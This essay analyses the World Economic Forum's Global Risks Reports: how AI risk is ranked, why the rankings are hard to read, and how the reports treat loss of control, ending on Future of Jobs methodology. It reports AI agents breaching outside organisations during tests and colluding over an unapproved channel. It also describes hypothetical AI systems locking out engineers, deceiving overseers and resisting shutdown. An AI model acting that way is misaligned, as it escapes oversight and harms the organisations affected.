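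On the Forum's map, each risk is a dot whose size depends on how many connections respondents made to and from it. The line between two risks is thicker the more often respondents chose one as a consequence of the other. The Forum left out any connection that fewer than 25% of respondents identified. This presumably means 25% of those who saw the risk in question, which for AI would be about 70 people.

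In "AI at large", the Forum shows the part of the map around the AI item, with 13 other risks:

- misinformation and disinformation, cyber insecurity, online harms, censorship and surveillance, and adverse outcomes of frontier technologies
- unemployment, inequality, societal polarization and erosion of human rights
- crime, disruptions to supply chains, disruptions to critical infrastructure, and geoeconomic confrontation

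The Forum names misinformation and cyber insecurity among the risks most closely associated with AI.

No line connects AI to armed conflict or to the item on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. This is surprising, because "AI at large" has a section on military misuse and mistakes, and respondents two years earlier cited "use in weapons and warfare" among their concerns. A line appears only if more than a quarter of respondents made the connection, so some may have linked AI with war, but the essay's emphasis still differs from the survey's.

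Loss of control is missing from the map for another reason. Respondents had to choose consequences from the same list of 33 risks, and loss of control is not on it. A respondent who believed that AI would escape human control could choose only harms that might follow, such as the disruption of infrastructure or the erosion of rights. The map therefore cannot show how many of the 934 respondents feared loss of control.

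The lines between risks are ambiguous, too. A respondent who says that the AI item triggers misinformation may mean that advances in AI will cause a wave of false news, or only that deepfakes are one of the adverse outcomes of AI. The second reading describes an overlap between two definitions rather than a cause and its effect. The same problem affects the 2024 map, where respondents saw only cyber insecurity and the concentration of technological power as driving the AI item. Those answers point to hackers and large companies as sources of harm, but respondents had no way to name the AI systems themselves as a source.

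### AI risk as part of other risks

One explanation the World Economic Forum offered for AI's low rank over two years is that respondents may count AI under other risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. The map shows a connection between AI and misinformation but not between AI and armed conflict, although someone who regards AI as part of modern warfare might not describe it as a trigger.

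Overlap between items can't fully explain why AI rose from 30th for 2028 to fifth for 2036. Respondents had the same items to choose from for both periods, so those who counted deepfakes under misinformation for 2028 presumably did so for 2036 too. Respondents must have expected some harms from AI to become much worse and recorded at least part of that change under the AI item.

It is hard to tell from the other ranks which harms these were. If respondents had expected mass layoffs and recorded them under unemployment, that item should have climbed over the longer period, but it slipped from 13th to 14th. They may have recorded the layoffs under AI instead, expected few layoffs, or been thinking about something else, such as loss of control. In the 2024 edition, when AI made a similar jump from 29th to sixth, the Forum thought the rise probably reflected the "systemic or even existential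 nature" of the risks. That may be right, but the Forum gave no breakdown of the ratings to support it.

### Does it help that the item excludes nothing?

The Forum could reply that a broad item is a strength. Nobody knows which harms from AI will matter most in 2036, and a list drawn up today would probably miss some of them. A list might also push respondents towards the harms it includes. With the present definition, a respondent who fears an outcome the Forum has never considered can still include it in her rating. The item can also stay the same as the technology changes, which makes scores easier to compare from year to year.

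This is a fair defence of the item as a measure of general unease about AI, and it means the Forum's survey does cover loss of control. But including a concern doesn't ensure that the score reflects it, and the more harms an item covers, the harder it is for readers to tell them apart.

The overlaps also make comparisons between years less reliable. Suppose a respondent fears only deepfakes. One year she counts them under misinformation and gives the AI item a 2. The next year, after reading a lot about image generators, she counts them under both and gives AI a 7, though her worry about deepfakes hasn't grown. If a tenth of respondents did the same, the AI item's mean would rise by 0.10 × 5 = 0.5, and readers would naturally mistake this for growing alarm.

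The Forum gives AI a single item but divides climate change among several. It has separate items for extreme weather, biodiversity loss and "critical change to Earth systems", which covers potentially irreversible, self-reinforcing changes such as the collapse of ice sheets. It added that last item in the 2024 edition, when it also gave AI its own item. Respondents can now report worries about floods next summer separately from worries about irreversible change, and readers can see a score for each. A single item called "adverse outcomes of climate change" would, like the AI item, have excluded nothing, but it would have combined these different worries in one score.

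## How has AI's rank changed, and does it follow events?

AI has had its own item in only three editions of the Global Risks Report (2024, 2025 and 2026). In all three, respondents ranked it near the bottom of the list for the next two years and near the top for the next ten. Neither rank has moved by more than two places, although AI systems changed a great deal between the first and third surveys.

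### From "technological advances" to AI

The 2022 edition covered harm from AI under a general item on adverse technological advances. A year later, the Forum listed AI as one example under "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies". The survey for that edition closed in autumn 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the next survey, chatbots were widely discussed, and the Forum had given AI its own item.

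| Edition | Item that covered AI | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Adverse technological advances | Outside the top ten | 8th (different question) |
| 2023 | Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | Outside the top ten | Outside the top ten |
| 2024 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 29th of 34 | 6th |
| 2025 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 31st of 33 | 6th |
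| 2026 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30th of 33 | 5th |

The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) lists the eighth place in 2022 alongside the later ranks. The 2022 rank comes from a question in which respondents picked the risks they expected to become critical threats in five to ten years. No technological risk made the top ten in the 2022 edition's severity ranking. The sequence from 8th to 6th to 5th therefore combines two questions about two different items, so it doesn't show a steady climb.

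AI's rank has barely changed since 2024. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, natural resource shortages fell from fourth to sixth on the ten-year list, so misinformation and AI each rose one place. AI could have risen this way without any change in its score.

Neighbouring ranks also have very similar scores. In the 2026 edition, AI ranks fifth over ten years with a score of 5.28, and geoeconomic confrontation ranks 19th with 4.57, an average difference of about 0.05 points per place. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 0.1 points, so a move of one place means almost nothing.

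The World Economic Forum nevertheless said in its press release for the 2026 edition that "AI anxiety soars". The AI risk had risen one place on each of the two main lists. The Forum may have meant the risk's jump between the two-year and ten-year lists, which was the largest for any risk, but that jump was just as large the year before.

The phrase fits the question about the coming year better. The Forum reports that the AI item entered the top ten there for the first time, in eighth place, with 4% of respondents choosing it as the most likely cause of a global crisis in 2026. The same respondents ranked AI 30th for the period to 2028 and fifth for the period to 2036. They didn't necessarily expect the danger to fade and then return, because a worried minority affects the ranking more when each person names a single risk, as in the 2026 question.

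The same is true of the Executive Opinion Survey (EOS), where AI ranked first in three countries and among the top five in 20. Opinion seems to be divided, and AI's 30th place mostly reflects respondents who aren't worried yet.

### Why AI ranks low over two years and high over ten

AI ranked 23 places higher over ten years than over two in the 2024 edition, and 25 places higher in each of the next two editions. In the 2026 edition, the only other risks that move more than 20 places are biodiversity loss, from 26th to second, and critical change to Earth systems, from 24th to third. Both usually do their damage slowly. Nearly all risks score higher over ten years than over two, so these three are unusual for how much further they rise than the rest.

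The World Economic Forum has interpreted AI's ranks differently in each edition. In 2024, it attributed the high ten-year rank to the possible "systemic or even existential nature" of the risks. The Forum uses "existential" loosely, so the word does not necessarily refer to human extinction. The 2026 edition also describes environmental risks as existential.

In 2025, the Forum warned that AI's low two-year rank should not lead to complacency, given how fast AI was changing and how widely people were using it. The World Economic Forum's *3 surprising findings in this year's Global Risks Report* (2025) left open whether people were underestimating how soon the harm might come or whether it really was "a long way off". Tochibayashi and Ota (2025), writing for the Forum, also raised the possibility of complacency. In 2026, the Forum suggested that respondents saw AI's risks as distant or counted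 them as part of other risks.

The simplest explanation is that respondents expect serious harm from AI, but not soon. Their answers about the general outlook for technology support this, since 32% expected it to be calm or stable over the next two years and only 18% over the next ten. The Forum notes that the technological outlook was relatively positive over both periods, whereas close to two-thirds of respondents expected a turbulent or stormy geopolitical outlook over the next two years.

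If many respondents had a fixed date in mind, AI should have started to climb the two-year list as that date came closer. The two-year period ended in 2026 for the first of the three editions and in 2028 for the latest, but AI's rank hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because someone who expected trouble in 2032 would have had no reason to raise their two-year rating yet.

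Respondents may instead have recorded near-term AI harms such as deepfakes under misinformation, though this kind of overlap can't account for the whole gap. Their two-year outlook for the technological category was fairly bright, which makes overlap look even less important. Misinformation and cyber insecurity are both in that category, so fears about AI recorded under either should have darkened the outlook. But the Forum puts armed conflict in the geopolitical category, so this evidence doesn't rule out that some respondents counted military AI under armed conflict.

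People know less about AI in 2036 than about AI in 2028, and that could affect their ratings. Most were still expressing a view, as nearly three-quarters gave AI a 5 or more over ten years, compared with about a quarter over two. Someone with no idea what to expect might choose a 4, the middle of the scale, but only 12% of respondents did, and such answers can't explain a ten-year average of 5.28.

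Alternatively, a respondent might give extra weight to the worst outcomes. She might think AI in 2036 could be anything from very helpful to catastrophic, and choose a 6 because it could be catastrophic. Someone confident that the harm will be serious but limited might also choose a 6. The survey doesn't ask respondents how sure they are, so the published figures can't distinguish between the two.

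Distance in time is probably the main explanation, since it fits both the technology outlook and the similar pattern for slow environmental risks. But it doesn't show which distant harm people had in mind, because mass unemployment and loss of control could both seem ten years away.

### Infectious disease before and after COVID-19

Saadia Zahidi describes the Global Risks Report as an early warning system, which implies that risks should rise in its rankings before they cause damage. The COVID-19 pandemic is a useful test because it was a global disaster of a kind the report already listed.

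The *Global Risks Report 2020* ranked infectious diseases tenth for impact and left them out of the ten most likely risks. Respondents answered its survey in autumn 2019, shortly before the first known cases of COVID-19, and the report came out in January 2020, while the virus was spreading in Wuhan. The 2021 edition ranked infectious diseases first for impact and fourth for likelihood.

In 2019, respondents recognised that a pandemic would be among the most damaging events on the list, and they reasonably ranked it below extreme weather for likelihood, since pandemics happen only a few times a century. But a reader looking for a warning in January 2020 would have had little reason to pick out infectious disease. It became prominent in the ranking only after the pandemic was widely known.

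By the 2026 edition, infectious diseases had dropped to 27th among two-year risks and 22nd among ten-year risks. The new rating method and the growing urgency of other risks may explain some of the fall, and better vaccine technology might justify a little more. But ten years is long enough for another pandemic, and a fall from the top of the list to 22nd looks a lot like the memory of the last one fading.

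The Forum's respondents aren't unusual in this. The United Nations surveyed about 1,300 people across 155 countries for its 2026 report on global risks, and found that new pandemics and biological risks had fallen more in perceived importance than any other risk.

### Other ranks that moved with events

Over the last three editions of the Global Risks Report, the two-year ranks of several other risks have moved more than AI's.

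| Item | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 29 | 31 | 30 |
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| Armed conflict (in 2024, only between states) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Inflation | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| Economic downturn | 9 | 19 | 11 |
| Crime and illicit economic activity | 28 | 11 | 23 |

Inflation fell 22 places in the ranking in one year, after the price rises of 2022 and 2023 slowed in many countries. Respondents were asked to rate risks over the next two years, but they seem to have relied heavily on the previous year's events.

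The ranking can also lag behind events, as it did with armed conflict. On the question about the coming year, armed conflict rose from eighth in the 2024 edition to first in the 2025 edition, when 23% of respondents chose it. The World Economic Forum acknowledged in the 2025 edition that armed conflict "was overlooked as a leading two-year risk two years ago". It was referring to the edition published in January 2023, almost a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

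Geoeconomic confrontation is the best evidence that the Forum's rankings can anticipate events. The Forum points out that it ranked ninth on the ten-year list in both the 2022 and 2023 editions, then first on the two-year list in 2026. The Forum sees this as a long-term concern becoming a short-term reality. Respondents deserve some credit for placing it in the top ten that early.

But the concern faded in the 2024 edition, when the severity scores for geoeconomic confrontation fell significantly over both periods and it ranked 14th over two years and 16th over ten. Its two-year rank then rose to ninth and, after a year of uncertainty about tariffs and trade policy, to first. A company that relied on the 2024 ranking would have worried less about tariffs at the wrong time.

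Changes in the crime item's rank may have had little to do with events. It rose 17 places in the 2025 edition, when the Forum moved cybercrime into it, and fell 12 places in the next edition, when ransomware was back under cyber insecurity. Changes to the list can therefore look like changes of opinion, which is another reason to be careful with the AI item's short history.

A few famous cases can't show how well the ranking anticipates events, because people remember the shocks it missed more easily than the ones it anticipated. A fairer test would compare every highly ranked risk with what happened afterwards. The Forum's five-year comparison only checks the ranks against earlier ranks.

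The scores are hard to test against events. If the AI item scores 5.28 for the next ten years, no event in 2036 could prove that score right or wrong. The question about the coming year is easier to check, since a "material crisis on a global scale" either happens in 2026 or doesn't, but someone would still have to decide whether, say, a tariff dispute or a stock-market crash counts as one.

### Has AI's rank followed events?

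So far, AI's rank has hardly followed events. Companies rolled out AI products on a huge scale between the surveys for the 2024 and 2025 editions, yet AI fell from 29th to 31st in the two-year risk ranking. The Forum found this surprising and remarked on it. One possible reason is that the risks that rose sharply had produced visible crises, such as wars or new tariffs, while AI had mostly produced new products. People who use a chatbot at work for a year without any disaster might reasonably become less worried about the next two years.

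Other surveys suggest that opinion may have begun to shift in 2026. The United Nations found that concern about AI and frontier technologies, including the concentration of power, had risen sharply since its first survey in 2024. *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the latest survey ran from 19 February to 24 April 2026, roughly half a year after the Forum's. It also reports that AI risks stood out among respondents in East and Southeast Asia, much as they did in the Forum's EOS.

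The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the UN asked different people its own questions about 28 risks. But if concern did rise between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, the Forum's latest ranking came too early to show it. The UN survey also ended before the most serious AI incidents of the year became public.

### What the 2026 edition could not reflect

The Forum closed the survey for the 2026 edition on 22 September 2025 and continued its interviews and workshops with experts until November. Neither the ranks nor the essays could therefore reflect a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission.

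In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation the same month. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

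Anthropic disclosed a smaller set of cases at the end of July, in which its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

These incidents don't amount to loss of control as the Safety Report defines it, because that requires people to have no clear path to regaining control. OpenAI moved to contain its agents after tracing the attack to them. But nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to work out that they were probably responsible. Respondents in September 2025 had to rely mostly on laboratory experiments to imagine AI agents acting outside anyone's instructions, while those asked a year later could remember a case from the news.

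In late 2026, anyone who cites AI's 30th place as evidence that leaders aren't worried about the near future is therefore relying on opinions more than a year old. Leaders might still hold those opinions, but the 2026 edition can't show that they do.

### The next survey

If the Forum keeps to its previous calendar, respondents to the next GRPS answered in August and September 2026, and the results will appear in January 2027. Atkinson (2025), in *From a risky to a resilient future*, described the same timing for the previous edition, which was due at the start of the year, before the Davos meeting. On that schedule, respondents would have known about the July incidents, but those who answered in the first two weeks would not have seen METR's findings, published on 26 August. The Forum could compare early and late answers to see whether the findings made a difference.

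The next EOS results will probably be less up to date. Executives answered the last survey between March and June. On the same schedule, they would have finished the 2026 survey before the attack on Hugging Face. The 2027 edition could then contain one survey from before the incidents and one from after. If AI rose in the GRPS but not in the EOS, the dates alone might explain the difference.

The Forum has surveyed at least one group of experts since July. Gulf News' *WEF survey* reports on a poll of chief economists between 4 and 20 August 2026, in which 97% expected AI adoption to increase over the next year and 69% expected meaningful productivity gains. Their reported worries were about data centres: 79% expected a backlash from local communities, 78% expected higher electricity prices, and 61% doubted that the investment would create many jobs. The questions Gulf News describes are about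 growth, prices and employment, so the results are not evidence that the economists were calm about AI agents.

Risk officers would be a more natural group to ask. In the Forum's 2024 survey of risk officers, 71% were concerned about severe effects on their organisations from cyber risk and criminal activity. Atkinson collected thoughts on global risks from some members of the Forum's Chief Risk Officers Community in November 2025, well before the incidents.

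If AI follows the pattern of other risks, it should rise on the two-year list in January 2027. The rise could be modest, since armed conflict took a couple of years to reach the top. Some respondents may also see the break-ins as ordinary hacking and rate cyber insecurity higher instead. Cyber insecurity was already sixth on the two-year list, so even a large increase in concern would move it up only a few places.

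## What do the Global Risks Reports say about loss of control in their text?

The survey scores don't separate fear of losing control of AI from fear of deepfakes or unemployment, but in the written chapters the Forum's staff can name the danger they mean. The 2026 edition calls a loss of control to AI systems "the ultimate threat to societies" and gives it six sentences. In 2015, the Forum explained a way of losing control that the 2026 edition leaves out.

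### The 2015 and 2017 editions

In the 2015 edition, the Forum reported that the most-cited living AI scientists expected human-level AI in the second half of this century, if not sooner, and much more intelligent systems a few years or decades later. It added that the consequences could be catastrophic if people mishandled the transition. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge reprinted much of this AI passage.

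The Forum thought it unlikely that AI would suddenly become conscious and malicious, as in films. Citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell, it described the core problem as aligning AI systems' goals with people's. If developers get the goals of a smarter-than-human system slightly wrong, they may be unable to stop it from using every available resource to pursue those goals, just as chimpanzees can't stop humans from doing what they want.

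For example, a company might tell an AI system to minimise power cuts on an electricity grid. The system might infer that engineers cause short power cuts whenever they switch it off for maintenance, and lock them out of the control room's computers. This could happen without malice, because the company didn't specify in the goal that the engineers should stay in charge.

Two years later, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2017* (2017) included a chapter on the subject, "Assessing the Risk of Artificial Intelligence". According to the Forum's summary, the chapter covers the risks of moving decisions from humans to AI programs, and the debate about whether and how to prepare for machines with greater general intelligence than people. The Forum wrote that "some serious thinkers" feared AI could one day pose an existential threat. The chapter covers more than the 2026 passage, which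 doesn't mention superhuman machines, but in 2017 the Forum attributed the fear to other people, while in 2026 it made the claim in its own voice.

The World Economic Forum also asked that year's survey respondents about 12 emerging technologies. More than 40% of them put "artificial intelligence and robotics" among the three technologies most in need of better governance, and on average they rated both its benefits and its negative consequences higher than those of most other technologies on the list. The Forum described the category as machines that can substitute for humans, which may have led many respondents to think of jobs. In 2017, too, the Forum's writers discussed machines more intelligent than people, but its survey showed only that respondents wanted better governance in general.

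### "AI in charge"

The title of the 2024 chapter, "AI in charge", refers to a small number of people gaining control through technology, not to people losing control of AI. The World Economic Forum introduces the chapter by asking whether new technologies could put "tech – and its concentrated owners – in charge", and later warns that technology companies could end up largely in charge of prices and privacy.

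One sentence near the start is about the AI systems themselves. The Forum writes that new risks will come from self-improving generative models that are given increasing control over the physical world, and that the effects can be profound even if nobody misuses AI. The only consequence it names is large-scale change to "socioeconomic structures", which is vague. The sentence comes close to describing loss of control, but the Forum doesn't say whether people could stop these systems or take back control.

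Most of the chapter is about the dominance of a few companies and countries, the gap between people with and without access to AI, and war. The part on war again comes closest to discussing loss of control. The Forum considers weapons that choose their own targets and even set their own goals. It also imagines an AI system that mistakes a rival's fighter jets flying close to its airspace, a familiar show of strength, for an attack. These are mainly fears of a terrible error in a crisis, which could start a war even if commanders might be able to switch the system off soon afterwards.

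The 2025 edition warns against complacency about AI, but it uses the words "losing control" in the title of a chapter on biotechnology.

### The passage in "AI at large"

The 2026 passage on control consists of two short paragraphs at the end of "Purpose in drift", the part of the chapter about what happens to people when machines take over their work. The earlier paragraphs cover the loss of professional identity, the effects of long unemployment on mental health, AI companions that make people lonelier, and deepfakes that leave citizens unable to agree on basic facts.

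The Forum argues that power could pass from people to AI systems within ten years, in a "creeping, structural shift", even if AI improves only modestly. AI agents, robots and automated infrastructure would gradually take over functions that people used to perform, and people would lose influence over the economy, culture and government. The Forum also argues that the more companies use AI agents to develop other AI agents, the greater the risk that they stop understanding how their systems work.

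This passage meets the earlier test for loss of control because it describes power moving from people to AI systems. The word "structural" suggests that the shift would be hard to undo, though the Forum doesn't say so outright.

Two other sentences in the chapter relate to loss of control. In the introduction, the Forum says that people could, in an extreme scenario, cede control over many aspects of society to AI. In the part on jobs, it imagines AI systems whose autonomy and reasoning go beyond the constraints people programmed, but it then discusses their effects on the labour market rather than how to control them.

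### Gradual disempowerment

The Forum cites Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) for the idea of a creeping shift of power. Their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling or seizing power.

Their argument starts from the reasons large institutions serve people at all. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they need them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and newspapers need writers and readers. An institution that needs people has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, even if nobody at the top cares about them.

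AI could gradually remove that need. If software does a job better or more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff risks losing customers to one that doesn't, and a government that relies on human analysts may fall behind a rival state. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, so this can happen without anyone planning it or making a mistake.

As institutions need people less, people lose influence over them. Suppose a government gets half its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon leave it short of money, so it has good reason to listen to workers. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. The government now gets 5% of its revenue from wages and most of the rest from a few companies that run data centres. A strike would barely affect it. Citizens could still vote, but politicians would have much more to fear from the companies moving abroad.

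Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losses in one area make losses in others more likely. People with less money have less political influence, and people who get most of their news from AI systems may be less inclined to object. Normally, voters can use the state to correct the economy, for example by breaking up a monopoly. That stops working if they are also losing influence over the state, and the loss could then become effectively irreversible.

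The main objection is that somebody would own these AI systems. If the systems do what their owners want, power moves from workers to owners, so humans still hold it. The result would be extreme inequality, which is bad, but not a loss of control to AI. Ordinary people might even have their own AI assistants to follow politics and look after their interests.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that it isn't enough for each system to follow its designers' intentions, because competition limits what owners can do with their systems. Suppose the director of a shipping company overrules her AI system whenever she doesn't understand its plans, and the system was right nine times out of ten. She will lose business to a rival who never overrules his. In time, both directors will approve whatever their systems propose, and neither will have much say in the industry's direction.

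This answer is convincing where competition is fierce. It is weaker for a dictator or monopolist with no serious rivals, who could overrule the systems and keep real power. Automation could therefore end with a small number of people ruling rather than with everyone losing power. Nobody knows how probable either outcome is, because the paper's argument is theoretical and there is no close historical precedent. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes than other states do, but even they need human soldiers and officials.

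The Forum kept the outline of the argument but left out most of the reasoning. It doesn't explain that people have influence partly because institutions need them, so a reader may not see why people would lose their say in government when robots take over their jobs. It also adds the period "over the next decade", presumably because the longer period in its survey is ten years, though the argument doesn't depend on it.

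### AI systems that develop AI systems

For the paragraph on AI research, the World Economic Forum cites *How AI Can Automate AI Research and Development*, a 2024 commentary from RAND, an American research organisation.

Developing an AI model involves writing code, designing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. AI agents that can do some of this work help a company build better agents, which can do more of the work on the next model. If a company needs 12 months to develop the first generation of models, and each generation halves the time needed for the next, four generations would take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 22.5 months instead of 48.

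The gain is smaller if the company can't speed up part of the work. Suppose 6 of the 12 months go on training runs that depend on scarce chips, and only the other 6 months halve with each generation. Four generations would then take 12 + 9 + 7.5 + 6.75 = 35.25 months. Much of the disagreement about how far AI could speed up its own development is about bottlenecks like this, which the Forum doesn't discuss.

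The Forum's concern about faster progress is that engineers who leave most of the design work to agents may no longer know why a system behaves as it does, and that regulators may still be writing rules for one generation when the next arrives. In its 2024 chapter, the Forum called these the "Black Box Problem" and the "Pacing Problem". The 2026 passage adds a reason both could get worse quickly. The 2024 chapter also mentions that companies use AI to achieve the next breakthrough in AI, but the Forum worried then that nobody would be able to catch up with the leading companies.

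People can also control something they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they could stop whenever they liked. The Forum doesn't mention that an AI system might mislead people about what it is doing or resist when they try to stop it, either of which would make poor understanding much more dangerous.

### What the passage leaves out

The 2026 passage covers only passive loss of control, in which people hand over power to AI systems. It omits active loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend, deceive the people who oversee them or avoid shutdown. The Forum had explained in 2015 how a slightly wrong goal could lead to the active kind.

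The omission is surprising because relevant sources were easy to find. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, discusses loss of control, but it isn't among the 26 endnotes to "AI at large". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats misaligned AI systems as one of three main kinds of AI risk, but the World Economic Forum cites it only for a statement about the military use of AI in Ukraine.

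The Forum does not explain why it chose the gradual version. It may have done so because that version follows naturally from a discussion of work and purpose, and because the report's readers would find it easier to believe. Most executives have watched software take over tasks in their own companies, but in 2025 they would have known of deceptive AI systems mainly from accounts of laboratory experiments.

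Readers who know only the gradual version of loss of control may draw the wrong lesson. A bank that worries about handing over too many decisions could require a human manager to approve every large loan and consider the problem solved. But if the AI system advising the managers hides some options to steer them towards the one it favours, they will sign every approval without really being in control. The bank would have to test whether the system is honest with them to find this out, and nothing in the Forum's passage would prompt it to do that.

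### How much weight does the passage carry?

The two paragraphs make up about 145 of the chapter's roughly 2,800 words, or about 5%. The parts on jobs and on military AI are each about four times as long.

The chapter opens with a three-bullet summary covering rising unemployment alongside rising productivity, the loss of purpose and of agreement on facts, and the escalation of conflicts. None of the bullets mentions loss of control. Nor does the chapter's summary in the report's key findings, which refers only to effects on labour markets, societies and global security. Someone who reads only these summaries won't learn that the report treats loss of control as the ultimate threat.

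The passage on loss of control is short, but length is a crude measure of importance. Loss of control is the only risk in the chapter that the Forum calls an ultimate threat, and the Forum may have written little because it had little evidence to report. The passage also lacks an example, though the Forum gives one for unemployment, a "white-collar rust belt" of angry former professionals in cities that now depend on office work, and one for war, the misread missile test.

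### Recommendations and respondents' remedies

Most of the "Actions for today" at the end of the chapter concern work and welfare. The World Economic Forum recommends reskilling, job creation in growing sectors, help for young and older workers, wider access to AI, public education and new forms of social protection. Only the last of the three paragraphs, 64 words out of about 340, deals with rules for AI systems. In it, the Forum calls for coordination on minimum standards of safety, transparency and ethical use, particularly for military, biometric and large-scale decision-making systems. It compares the cooperation needed to cooperation on nuclear and biological weapons.

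The 2024 chapter says less about loss of control but includes more measures that might help prevent it. It lists proposals for licensing the most powerful systems, restricting access to computing power, auditing, and compulsory incident reporting. It also discusses an international scientific body for AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and a registry of crucial AI systems.

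| Measure | Edition | How it might help against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing the most powerful systems | 2024 | A regulator could refuse a licence if the developer can't show that it can shut the system down |
| Tiered access to computing power | 2024 | Governments could limit who trains very capable systems |
| Compulsory reporting of incidents | 2024 | Regulators would hear about systems that had acted without permission |
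| Reskilling workers | 2026 | People would stay useful to employers for longer, and so keep some influence |
| Social protection | 2026 | Very little, because it replaces income but not influence |
| Minimum safety standards | 2026 | It depends on the standards, which could include a human power to overrule the system |

Of the Forum's recommendations, social protection fits its warning least well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that someone who lives on payments from a state that needs neither her work nor her taxes is in a weak position, because she has little means of making the state keep paying. The Forum worries about life on a universal basic income mainly because people might find it meaningless.

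The Forum also wants governments to monitor AI's effects much as they monitor financial markets, by tracking job churn, trust and political volatility. A government worried about gradual disempowerment would need other information, such as which public decisions AI systems now make and whether officials could still make them without AI.

Survey respondents had their own say on remedies. For each risk that they had rated 6 or 7 over ten years, the World Economic Forum asked them which approaches had the most potential for reducing it. They could choose up to three from a list of nine:

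- national and local regulations, treaties between small groups of countries, and global treaties
- financial instruments (such as insurance), development assistance, and corporate strategies
- research and development, public awareness and education, and "multistakeholder engagement", which covers platforms for sharing knowledge

In the text of the 2026 chapter, the World Economic Forum singles out public awareness and education. Respondents had already favoured this approach for AI in the 2024 edition, along with national regulation and global treaties.

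These choices are weak evidence of what respondents feared. Someone might choose research and development because they worry about loss of control and want to fund work on AI systems that reliably accept being switched off, or because they worry about deepfakes and want to fund software that detects them. Someone who chose global treaties might want limits on the most powerful AI systems or a ban on autonomous weapons.

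### How the idea entered the report

Elsewhere in "AI at large", the World Economic Forum cites its survey where it can. For instance, when it argues that unemployment would divide societies, it mentions that respondents' answers made inequality the most interconnected risk. For loss of control, it cites only the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and the RAND commentary, since none of its published survey results isolates the subject.

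Kulveit and colleagues posted their paper on 29 January 2025, about two weeks after the 2025 edition of the Global Risks Report came out, so the 2026 edition was the first that could draw on it. From May to November 2025, the Forum gathered ideas in interviews and workshops with experts, including the report's advisory board and a group of chief risk officers. One of these experts may have raised the subject, or a staff member may have come across the paper. The Forum doesn't credit ideas in the chapters to individuals, so outsiders can't tell how the subject came up.

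Individual researchers evidently also influenced the 2015 edition. CSER noted that the edition's passage on AI reinforced the message of Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, both advisers to the centre.

The Forum's 2026 report describes loss of control as the ultimate threat, but that description comes from a handful of academics rather than from the survey of over a thousand leaders that readers associate with the report. It would therefore be false to write that global leaders hold this view, and the disclaimer means that the Forum itself doesn't necessarily agree. The academics' concern still belongs in the report, because the Forum consults experts so that the chapters can go beyond the survey. Respondents can overlook a danger, as the Forum suspected they had with technology in the 2022 edition.

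Whether the report discusses loss of control depends on who writes it and who advises them, so the idea can drop out without anyone having changed their mind. The 2015 edition mentions the problem of misaligned goals, but the 2026 passage does not, although researchers had far more evidence about it by then. If the 2027 edition has no passage on loss of control, the Forum may simply have chosen other themes for its essays.

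## How does the Future of Jobs Report arrive at its job numbers?

The World Economic Forum asks large employers which of their job roles will grow or shrink over five years. It averages the answers for each role and multiplies the result by the number of people who do that kind of work worldwide. From the answers of about a thousand companies, the 2025 edition estimates that 170 million jobs will be created and 92 million lost by 2030, a net gain of 78 million.

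*The Future of Jobs Report 2027*, the sixth edition, published on 3 December 2026, updates these figures. It projects that 217 million jobs will be created and 128 million lost by 2032, a net gain of 89 million.

### The questionnaire

Companies answered the 2025 edition's 38-question survey online between May and September 2024. The World Economic Forum distributed it through its own network and partners in each region, such as Waseda University in Japan and the Confederation of Indian Industry. It asked the partners to approach a cross-section of the leading companies in their economy. This is a sensible way to reach busy executives, but the sample isn't random, and a company with no ties to the Forum or its partners had little chance of taking part.

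The companies came from 22 industry groups, from mining to telecommunications. Each could link its answers to as many as three industries and ten economies, and more than half operated in more than one economy. One questionnaire from a multinational's head office could therefore count towards the results for Germany, Brazil and Japan.

The questionnaire had five parts:

- the trends and technologies that the company expected to affect it, and the obstacles to change
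- the job roles it expected to grow, shrink or stay the same
- the skills it would need, and its plans for training
- its ways of finding and keeping staff
- the division of tasks between people and machines

The job numbers come from the second part. Respondents sorted roles from a standard list into four groups of up to five roles each: main roles that would grow, main roles that would decline, main roles that would stay stable, and small but strategically important roles that would grow. They then estimated each group's share of the workforce and how much the growing and declining groups would change.

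Respondents seem to have given one estimate for each group of roles rather than one for each role. Suppose a hospital company puts nurses and data analysts in the growing group and expects the group to grow by 10%. The Forum would count 10% growth for both roles, even if the company plans to hire many analysts and hardly any nurses.

### From answers to a growth rate

The Forum combines the answers for each role into a single rate. Suppose 100 companies list accountants among their roles. Fifty expect a decline, by 20% on average, 30 expect no change and 20 expect growth, by 10% on average. If accountants make up the same share of the workforce at every company, the calculation is:

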